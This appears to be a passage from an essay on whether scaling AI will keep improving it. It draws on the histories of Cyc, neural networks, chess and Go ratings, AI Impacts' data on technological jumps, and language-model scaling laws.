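Cyc is the closest precedent for the scaling conjecture, because its founder, Douglas Lenat, bet openly that scaling up a known method far enough would produce general intelligence. Lenat had earlier written two programs that made discoveries and then stalled. The first, AM, began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and rediscovered the prime numbers. The second, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, and ran for several thousand hours on half a dozen subjects. Lenat had expected computer time to be the limit, but he concluded that the programs had contained too little knowledge about the world to keep learning.

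In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, Douglas Lenat set out to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that machine learning and language understanding had both had trouble "scaling up" without it. Lenat's staff recorded facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that a dropped apple falls and that an apple is not bigger than a person (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016).

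Lenat and Feigenbaum explained why this should lead to general intelligence. People enter facts at a roughly constant rate, but a machine learns faster the more it already knows. They foresaw three stages: people would enter knowledge by hand, then Cyc would learn mainly by reading, and finally it would do research of its own. A simplified version of their argument fits in one line. If K is the number of facts in the system, h the number that staff add each year, and r the number the machine learns each year per fact it already has, then

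facts added per year = h + r × K

At first, nearly all the growth comes from h, the facts added by staff. When K passes h/r, the machine adds more than the staff do, and growth becomes exponential. If h is 100,000 and r is 0.2, this happens at 500,000 facts. If r is zero, growth never becomes exponential, however large K gets.

Cyc's developers thought it would need 20–50% of what everybody knows, and estimated that all of that common knowledge would take about a million frames, or entries for single concepts. One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. Another came from Minsky, who assumed four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or 800,000 in 200,000 hours. Counting the brain's connections gave far larger numbers, which the developers set aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. They called the evidence for their three-stage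 plan "moderate" and the evidence for finishing by 2000 only "suggestive".

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, reported encouraging early results. There were half a million entries, and he found that each new one took less work because the basic concepts it needed were usually there already. He expected the number of entries to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994, and he expected the system to learn mostly by itself from around then.

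Liu (2025), in *Cyc*, a history based on archives, gives the totals after four decades. They compare with the 1987 plan as follows:

| | Plan of 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | about 200 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Money | about $50 million | about $200 million |
| Time | a decade of hand entry, then a decade mostly of reading | about 40 years, mostly of hand entry |
| Size | under 1 million frames | about 30 million assertions |
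| Learning by itself | from the mid-1990s | never |

The two sizes are in different units, since one frame holds several assertions. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, counted about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, or about ten axioms per concept. At that ratio, a million concepts would need 10 million axioms, and the 20–50% that was supposed to be enough would be 2 to 5 million. Cyc had about 15 million by 2015, well past that threshold, but the predicted change had not occurred.

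The main obstacle was getting Cyc to read English. It could turn its formal statements into stiff English, but turning English into formal statements requires working out, for example, that the pen in "the ink is in the pen" is a writing tool and not an enclosure for sheep. In 2006 an automatic method got about half its sentences right. As late as 2023, staff still checked each new axiom by hand for accuracy, generality and context. So r stayed close to zero. Cyc also reasoned more slowly as it grew. The developers wrote more than 1,000 specialised inference programs, and in 2010 they switched off the most general one because Cyc ran faster without it.

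Liu estimates that the number of assertions in Cyc doubled about every six years, which is fairly smooth growth in the system's input. Cyc's developers published no systematic tests, so nobody outside the company can say how its abilities changed as it grew. The cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. This might have been the start of the promised acceleration, or it might reflect the entry of business rules that clients had already written down, which are easier to enter than common sense.

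Cyc was of some use. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Cyc's clients included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, and Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it early on, credits it with techniques that are now widespread. By Lenat's account, 95% of the assertions Cyc used for the Cleveland Clinic were already in the system. So its general knowledge did carry over to new tasks, and the failed part of the bet was the claim that it would start to learn.

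Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong that people had to build the foundation by hand. They had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's wishful thoughts, yet language models later learned much of the same common sense from text.

### Neural networks before and after 2012

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It passes the error back from the output, layer by layer, to work out how to change each weight. This removed the perceptron's limit, and researchers could hope to improve their networks by adding layers and data. By the late 1990s banks were using networks trained this way to read a sizeable share of American cheques.

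Deeper networks, however, often did no better than shallow ones. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the unit's response curve, which was never more than 1/4 for the curve then in common use. Over ten layers, this factor alone can shrink the signal to (1/4)¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size, so the early layers hardly learned. Data and computing power were also scarce. Many researchers moved to simpler statistical methods that worked about as well and were easier to use.

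This stall ended without a change in the basic idea. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It closely resembled the networks that read cheques, but it had about 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in a well-known cheque reader. Its units had a response curve that lets the error signal through undiminished, and it trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. By 2015 the best error rate in the contest was below 4%.

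AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and eight years later GPT-3 took about 600,000 times as many. During those years researchers also moved from labelled photographs to raw text and, for language, adopted a new network design called the transformer. This history supports expecting gains to continue, but it doesn't show how much of the past improvement came from scale and how much from the new designs. Counting past failures can also mislead. Someone who listed neural networks as a failed paradigm in 2005, which was fair given the previous decade, would have been badly wrong about the next one.

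| Case | Input | How far it grew | What improved | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | Units and examples | Hundreds of units | Recognising simple shapes | One adjustable layer cannot express some patterns |
| General search | Computing speed | With each generation of computers | Puzzles and games | Choices multiply at every step |
| Expert systems | Hand-written rules, inference speed | Over 10,000 rules in a large system | Narrow professional tasks | Slow hand entry, failure outside the subject |
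| Cyc | Hand-written facts | About 30 million | Database queries, business software | Could not learn by reading |
| Neural networks before 2012 | Layers and data | Typically thousands to millions of parameters | Handwriting | Weak training signals, too little data and compute |
| Deep learning since 2012 | Compute, data and network size | 600,000 times the compute by 2020 | Vision, speech, games, language | No general stall so far |

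### "The Bitter Lesson"

The computer scientist Rich Sutton reads the same history as a reason for optimism about scale. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that he thinks has recurred for 70 years. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Later the program stops improving, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. He gives four examples:

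- Chess programs that searched deeply beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- In Go the same thing happened about 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
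- In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if they will always have today's computers. On that assumption, adding human knowledge is the best way to improve a system. He doesn't mention Cyc, but it fits his account of hand-built knowledge better than any of his own examples. Lenat and Feigenbaum had written that raw speed might be enough for two of those examples, chess and understanding spoken words, because these tasks require a fixed level of performance, but not for problems that keep getting harder.

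One objection is that Sutton chose fields in which computation had won. His list omits the Fifth Generation project, which also relied on computation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 that people had moved human knowledge into the design of the networks and the labelling of the data rather than removing it. Sutton concedes part of this when he says that vision networks still build in convolution, which makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image.

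The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies that support Sutton. One found that 20 years of papers at a leading computer vision conference adhered strongly to his principles. That shows what researchers chose to do, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of results. The other study compared results in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, and found that general methods for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements specific to that field.

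Sutton's pattern implies little about any particular method, and this matters more for forecasting. The statistical speech models beat the hand-built ones, then improved slowly for years until neural networks overtook them. Large language models could be overtaken too. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that these models depend on text that people have written, and that systems which learn from their own experience will eventually overtake them. His lesson therefore supports continuation for AI as a whole, provided that computation keeps getting cheaper, but it does not support sufficiency.

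### Counting the stalls

Laplace's rule turns such histories into a probability. If k of n past cases stalled, the chance that the next one will is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule follows from assuming at the start that every stall rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The answer depends on which cases go in:

| Cases counted | Stalls | Chance that the next one stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, search, hand-written knowledge, early neural networks | 4 of 4 | 5/6, or 83% |
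| The same, with Cyc separate from expert systems | 5 of 5 | 6/7, or 86% |
| The first four, with early neural networks as a pause and not a stall | 3 of 4 | 4/6, or 67% |
| Sutton's four: chess, Go, speech, vision | 0 of 4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| Sutton's four, with the slowdown in statistical speech models as a stall | 1 of 4 | 2/6, or 33% |
| Those four, plus general search and the Fifth Generation | 3 of 6 | 4/8, or 50% |

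The count of four stalls in four cases is only partly right. Perceptrons fit only loosely because nobody scaled them far, but leaving them out changes little, since three stalls in three cases still give 80%. Early neural networks are a bigger problem for the count. They stalled, but progress resumed once developers had more data, more compute and better training methods, and today's models descend from them.

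The count of none out of four is weaker evidence. Sutton's examples are fields rather than paradigms, and within speech and vision one method replaced another. A field can keep improving even if every method in it stalls, so his four cases are better evidence about AI in general than about language models. He also selected them for their outcome. Including the failed projects that relied on computation raises the estimate to 50%, which is what the rule gives with no cases.

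Even if one accepts the first count, four cases leave the true stall rate uncertain. Under Laplace's assumption, there is a 95% chance that the rate is above 55%, so a stall could be anything from slightly more likely than not to certain. The count also doesn't show when a stall would come or how capable the models would be by then. It is modest evidence that scaling is not sufficient, and hardly any evidence about the next few years.

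### Whether the old causes apply to language models

The causes of past stalls are more informative than their number. Cyc stalled because people had to enter its knowledge by hand. Language models mostly avoid this problem because they learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. But the supply of text is finite, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032.

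Transformers have a milder form of the perceptron's problem. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word, and some problems need more. Unlike Rosenblatt's machine, however, it can write down intermediate results and read them back, which gives it as many further steps as its developers are willing to pay for.

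Yann LeCun, who developed the cheque-reading networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that a language model's chance of answering correctly falls exponentially with the length of the answer, a problem that resembles the combinatorial explosion. If each word has a probability e of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1 in 1,000, a 1,000-word answer is right 37% of the time and a 5,000-word answer less than 1% of the time.

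The arithmetic is correct, but a model can sometimes correct its errors. If it corrects 99% of them, the 5,000-word answer is right 95% of the time. Models can now run the programs they write and submit proofs to software that checks every step, and by 2026 they were completing programming tasks that take thousands of steps. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest where the work is hard to check.

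A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to tell a real stall from a badly designed test. Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that models trained to reason step by step failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, took this as strong support for his view. The AI researcher Alex Lawsen replied that a tower of 15 discs takes 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write out, and that some of the other puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves, they wrote a correct one. The paper's finding that giving models the solution method did not help them carry it out is more convincing.

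Marcus argues more broadly that neural networks are brittle, working well near their training examples and becoming unreliable further away, much as expert systems did at the edge of their subject. In his view, training on most of the internet moves that edge much further out but does not remove it. He proposes combining networks with explicit rules and facts, and writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that he has argued for this throughout his career. Lenat came to a similar view, and near the end of his life he and Marcus wrote a paper that proposed joining a system like Cyc to a language model. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 32 authors, describes a comprehensive store of knowledge like Cyc as a goal that AI researchers still have.

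If Marcus is right, scaling the present recipe is not enough, but capabilities may still keep improving because developers can add the missing parts as they go. They already give models calculators, search engines and proof checkers. Marcus sees this as a concession to his side, while supporters of scaling answer that the model has learned when to use the tools. The two sides disagree partly about whether such additions count as part of the present recipe.

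LeCun also doubts that text contains enough information. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the largest language models get from nearly all public text. Lenat and Feigenbaum set aside this kind of large number in 1987. The comparison is weak because most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people born blind still learn to reason well. Developers also train models on images and video. LeCun's argument is stronger for robots and other machines that must act in the physical world than for mathematics or programming.

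Hand labour is the earlier obstacle to scaling most likely to return. After pretraining, developers now train models by trial and error on tasks whose answers can be graded. Computers can do much of the grading in mathematics and programming. In many other fields, companies pay specialists to write the tasks and marking schemes, which is much closer to how Lenat's staff worked. If skills learned in one field carry over to others, each new field should need fewer hours of specialists' time than the last. If they don't, the speed at which people can write tasks will limit progress in those fields, and r in the formula for Cyc will again be close to zero.

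## Long performance records in chess, Go and other technologies

The histories of AI paradigms explain why methods stalled, but they show little about how steadily performance rose between stalls. Judging that requires a task that stayed the same for decades while people kept measuring how well machines did it. Chess is the best example in AI. Other technologies have longer records, including one that begins with the pyramids. These records are mainly evidence about how smoothly performance improves, though some also show how long a trend can continue.

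### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures a jump by how far ahead of schedule it came. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

size of the jump in years = (new record − value expected from the trend) / progress per year

Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. The trend predicts 610 today. If someone now reaches 800, the jump is (800 − 610)/2 = 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is at least 10 years, "large" if it is at least 100, and "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

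Measuring jumps in years makes it possible to compare chess programs with steamships. But if a record stands still for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend all at once, the jump counts as zero, even though it would have astonished people at the time.

### Chess

Chess programs, like human players, have Elo ratings, which depend on their results against rated opponents. A player whose rating is d points above an opponent's can expect to score

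1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 50 points gives 57%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since 1984 by playing them against one another on standard hardware. The top program that year was rated 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the top rating rose fairly smoothly, by about 50 points a year, from 1985 to 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* continues the series to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

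The most notable jump came in 2008 and was about 200 points, or four years of progress at the usual rate. The association had just moved to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, and a strong new program took the lead at about the same time. Without the new computers, the jump would have been about a year and a half of progress.

During this period programs went from losing to world champions to beating them easily. A program rated 400 points below the champion can expect to score 9% against them. If its rating rises 50 points a year, it matches the champion's after eight years, and the program can expect to score 91% after sixteen. The public noticed one match, Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner to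 superhuman level.

Until 2018 the top chess programs mostly relied on deep search and hand-written rules for judging positions, so the rating series up to then shows smooth progress within one paradigm. Stockfish, the leading program, added a neural network in 2020. Extending the trend of 50 points a year from 1984 gives a rating of 3,481 for 2021, and Stockfish's rating that year was 3,547. If the ratings are comparable, Stockfish was just over a year ahead of the trend, so the change of method is hardly visible in the ratings.

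### Performance against computing power

The scaling conjecture is about compute, so it helps to plot performance against compute as well as against time. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, did this for two games and three practical tasks:

| Task | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
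| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting protein structures | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Finding oil (BP's offshore wells) | Success rate up by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The chess figure makes sense given how the programs work. Looking one move further ahead takes about six times the compute, and Grace cites experiments from the 1970s in which this added about 200 points. The regression gives a similar gain of 242 × log₁₀ 6, or 188 points. The last two rows of the table are much weaker evidence. Only five protein programs had usable compute figures, and Thompson and colleagues dropped three of the four oil companies they had planned to study because the data were sparse or implausible.

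In all five tasks, steady gains required exponential growth in compute. NOAA, the American weather agency, cut the error in its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while its computing power grew by 48% a year. Gains stay steady only while someone keeps paying for that growth. Thompson and colleagues expected progress to slow in many fields as chips improved more slowly.

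The 88% for chess probably overstates the contribution of compute. Programmers were improving their software during the same decades, and a regression on compute alone attributes much of that improvement to hardware. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress. With the same number of processors, the best program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year. *A closer look at chess scalings* estimates that modern software's advantage over older software is equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times the compute. The chess trend is therefore poor evidence that adding compute alone produces steady gains.

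Atari games are a more recent example. In early 2017, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, extended the trend in Atari scores and predicted that the best program's median score would reach 300–500% of a professional game tester's by the end of the year. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more compute than earlier programs. The best score with compute comparable to theirs was 223%, so the trend continued partly because developers used more compute.

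### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go programs improved less evenly than chess programs. Grace found that they gained an average of about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Weaker players start with extra stones on the board, so the number needed for an even game measures the gap in skill. In one annual challenge against young human players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but in another period it did not change for three years.

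Part of the reason was that programs did not always benefit from faster computers. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power made little difference between about 2000 and 2006, because Go has too many possible moves for the search that worked in chess. In 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it, largely at random. This method made extra power useful again and kept the best programs improving at their earlier rate of about a stone a year.

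In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with deep neural networks, beat the European champion 5–0. The next March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Yudkowsky called this a break in the trend, while Christiano thought it amounted to only a few years of progress. Their disagreement can be tested with AI Impacts' formula, given some rough assumptions. On computer-go.info's scale, where one dan equals one stone, Lee was about 9 dan. The best programs in early 2015 were about 6 dan, so AlphaGo gained at least three stones in a year.

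| Trend used | Earlier pace | AlphaGo's gain | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones, over three decades | 1 a year | 3 | 2 years |
| Stones, 2011–2015 | about 0.25 a year | 3 | 11 years |
| Elo, since the 1970s | 84 points a year | about 1,080 points | 12 years |

The last row uses AlphaGo's 99.8% win rate against other programs, which implies a lead of 1,080 points. This somewhat overstates its lead over the best of them, because some opponents were weak. The jump in the second row is long because progress had slowed after 2011. Anyone who ignored the slowdown would have been much less surprised. Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes Go programs, extended the trend in 2011 and expected superhuman play in four years, and it took about five.

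AlphaGo also had much more hardware than its rivals. At one event in November 2014, they ran on laptops with two processor cores, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 on little hardware to well over 3,000 on a large cluster. This supports Christiano's explanation that a rich laboratory had entered a field of small teams. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts, which lists Go performance adjusted for hardware as a particularly important case still to measure.

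*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a program with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the ability. Although AlphaGo's components had existed for years, no steady series of programs led up to its level of play. This is a good argument against inferring smooth gains in ability from smooth progress in research. In Thompson and colleagues' data, a typical Go program is about 400 points away from the level of play predicted from its compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold difference in compute. For chess, the typical gap is equivalent to about a sixfold difference.

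Progress was also faster after the jump. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that in October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top player in May. That implies a gain of about 360 points in five months, or more than four years of progress at the old pace. The arrival of deep learning therefore shows up in Go as both a jump equal to 2 to 12 years of progress and faster progress afterward.

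### Speech and image recognition

Grace's survey ended in 2013, when machine learning looked much less promising. In 2012, the speech researcher Roger Moore judged that error rates in transcribing conversation were levelling off at between 20% and 50%. In two earlier studies of broadcast news, errors had fallen by equal amounts each time the training data grew by the same factor. One extrapolation implied that perfect transcription would require training on between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings.

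Deep learning then changed the trend. Google reported that its speech recognition error rate had fallen from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015. These were Google's own tests, so the figures do not continue the older series, but such a fast fall shows that the apparent limit came from the old methods, not the task. Progress was still slower than some people hoped. Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of 2017, and judged afterwards that noise, accents and several people talking at once were still too difficult. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* now warns that Grace's findings predate the faster progress in machine learning.

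In image recognition, a single contest covers the change, but it had run for only two years before AlexNet. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 15.3% in 2012, when AlexNet won. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet was (25.8 − 15.3)/2.4 − 1, or about 3.4, years ahead of the trend. If errors instead fall by a constant percentage each year, it was about five years ahead. AI Impacts also puts the lead below ten years. All these estimates are weak because they extrapolate from only two earlier results.

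The change in slope was more important. Errors fell by about 9% in the year before AlexNet, then by about a third each year from 2012 to 2016. By then the best combination of networks had an error rate of 3.08%, against a reported human level of 5.1%, according to *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016). Software also contributed. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* cites a finding that later networks could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the compute, but warns that this number depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and score.

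### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies in general make sudden leaps. Its researchers collected about 90 suggested examples from friends, social media and web searches. They also offered $50 to $500 for good examples, Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported. They looked for historical data and calculated the size of the jump at each new record.

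AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, covers 38 trends. It found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them, and at least one of a hundred years or more in 15. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* lists them, beginning with the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC. Here are some of the results, including several smaller ones:

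| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 years |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 years |
| The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | Airspeed | 19 years |
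| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | under 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Elo rating | under 10 years |

Particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunication lines never jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. Nuclear weapons and the telegraph did, but they relied on physical effects that earlier explosives and mail ships had not used. The *Great Eastern* is a closer parallel to scaling, because its builders used familiar materials and engines to make a ship far larger than any before it. A jump in size needs only someone willing to pay for it, and the same was partly true of AlphaGo.

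The probability these results imply for such a leap in AI depends on whether a forecaster uses the rate per year or the rate per record. On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which implies a chance of about 1% per decade. But 1.4% of new records were such jumps, so if AI developers set five records a year, the chance of at least one jump in a decade would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 50%. The yearly rate is low partly because some of the trends include centuries in which hardly anyone set a record. The data do not settle which rate is the better guide for AI.

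Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Land speed records rose by 1.8 mph a year shortly before the first jet-propelled car and by 164 mph a year afterwards. Western Europe's output of books doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. Grace (2020) describes the jump at the Pyramid of Djoser as just the start of a change in the growth rate. When extrapolating a trend, such a change matters more than the jump, because its effects keep accumulating.

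### The airspeed record

The record for the fastest aircraft shows that a trend can outlast the technologies behind it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes it as three or four successive generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it.

Between 1903 and 1976 these replacements produced only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. The record had been rising by 16 mph a year, so the 310 mph gain equalled just over 19 years of progress, and it came about half a year after the previous record. The record then rose by 129 mph a year, eight times as fast as before. The first jets had entered service more than a decade earlier, so the jump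 did not coincide with the change from propellers to jets.

The airspeed record reached about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph) in 1976 and has stayed there since. Alexander argues that the last generation of engines had reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for something better. Until then, the record had risen for more than 70 years, although no single type of engine could have sustained the rise. A forecaster in 1935 who correctly predicted that propellers would reach a limit would have been wrong to conclude that airspeed would stop rising at that point. If AI resembles this case, progress could continue even if large language models reach a limit, provided that a successor is ready and developers can afford it.

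### Whether the chosen trends exaggerate jumps

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and says its sample is probably heavily skewed toward them. It found a large, robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends (32%), and treats that share as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* offers a rough check. It looked at 50 technologies and counted 12 with a big jump. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%. A reply to the essay described the rounds of selection AI Impacts' cases had gone through and suggested that even 8% may be too high. The true rate therefore seems to be several times lower than the original figure, though both the 12 and the one-third rest on quick judgments.

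Selection can also make progress look faster or smoother than it was. Grace points out that people tend to report on problems where progress is quick, and that developers concentrate on whatever a contest measures. The long chess series exists because chess has clear results and many people enjoy testing chess programs. Nobody kept a comparable record of common sense in programs.

### How much the measure matters

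We saw earlier that someone can nearly always find a smooth measure after the fact. AI Impacts' cases show how much the choice of measure matters. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight, but it is unclear whether they were an advance in energy per dollar. The telegraph cable put message speed 2,085 years ahead of its trend, but the capacity of telecommunication lines did not jump.

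How large a jump appears also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes normally grow by a constant percentage, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they follow a hyperbola, which grows by a rising percentage. Grace gives a similar example from chess, where the number of positions a program examines grows exponentially as computers double in speed, while its Elo rating grows by roughly equal steps.

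The chess result is fairly safe from this problem because chess organisations had adopted Elo ratings for human players long before the Swedish series began, so nobody chose the measure to make progress look smooth. For other technologies, AI Impacts' data suggest that large jumps are rarer in measures closer to what people want. Large jumps occurred in 11 of 16 trends in some feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the 6 trends in how well a product did its job. If large jumps were equally common in every kind of trend, at 15 in 38, the chance of finding none in six would be about 5%. This is modest evidence that progress will be smoother in AI's usefulness than in the size of models or training runs.

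### From one task to general ability

Even a perfectly smooth record for one task does not show when machines will master the next. Ten times the compute added almost the same number of rating points in chess (242) and Go (246). Yet Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power to beat Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov. Someone who knew the chess trend exactly could not have used it to work out how much compute beating a top Go player would take.

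The time machines spend within the human range also varies widely. AI Impacts (2020) found that machines took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts, and about 20 to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a strategy video game. Labelling photographs took only three years, but this was from untrained to trained human level.

A measure of general ability would average over many tasks, so it could rise smoothly even if particular abilities arrived suddenly or took years to appear. For example, in Grace's data on satisfiability problems (logic puzzles that also arise in checking computer chips), programs in an annual or biennial contest became 5–15% faster per year on average. In a separate set of problems, which a researcher had picked to show how fast the field was moving, one took more than 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.21 seconds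 in 1996, while another still took more than 3,000 seconds in 2001.

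## What scaling experiments show about smoothness

The records of chess and Go reflect both faster computers and better software, so they cannot show what compute achieves by itself, but scaling experiments can. Researchers keep the network design, training method and source of text the same, and train dozens or hundreds of models that differ only in size, amount of data and compute. They then fit a curve to the results. The best test of the curve is whether it predicts the results of a larger model left out of the fit.

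Google DeepMind's safety plan relies partly on smooth progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general abilities will improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as compute, data and research effort grow. Developers could then test their safety methods on each model and correct mistakes before building a much more capable one. Because the assumption ties progress to these inputs rather than to calendar time, progress could still speed up if AI takes over research.

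### Two formulas for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They fitted three formulas, each for the case where one input holds the model back and the others are plentiful:

- loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions;
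- loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens;
- loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days, divided between size and data in the best way.

Loss here is in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The large constants depend on how the developers split text into tokens, so the exponents matter more. Each formula is a power law, so multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

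| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from the third formula | 2.66 | 2.37 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 1.68 |

The compute trend held over eight powers of ten. Design details mattered little, and a network could be 40 times wider relative to its depth with nearly the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trends had to level off eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, about three times GPT-3's compute, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

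Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula covers size and data together:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. If a developer enlarges the network without adding data, the third term stays the same and the gains shrink toward zero.

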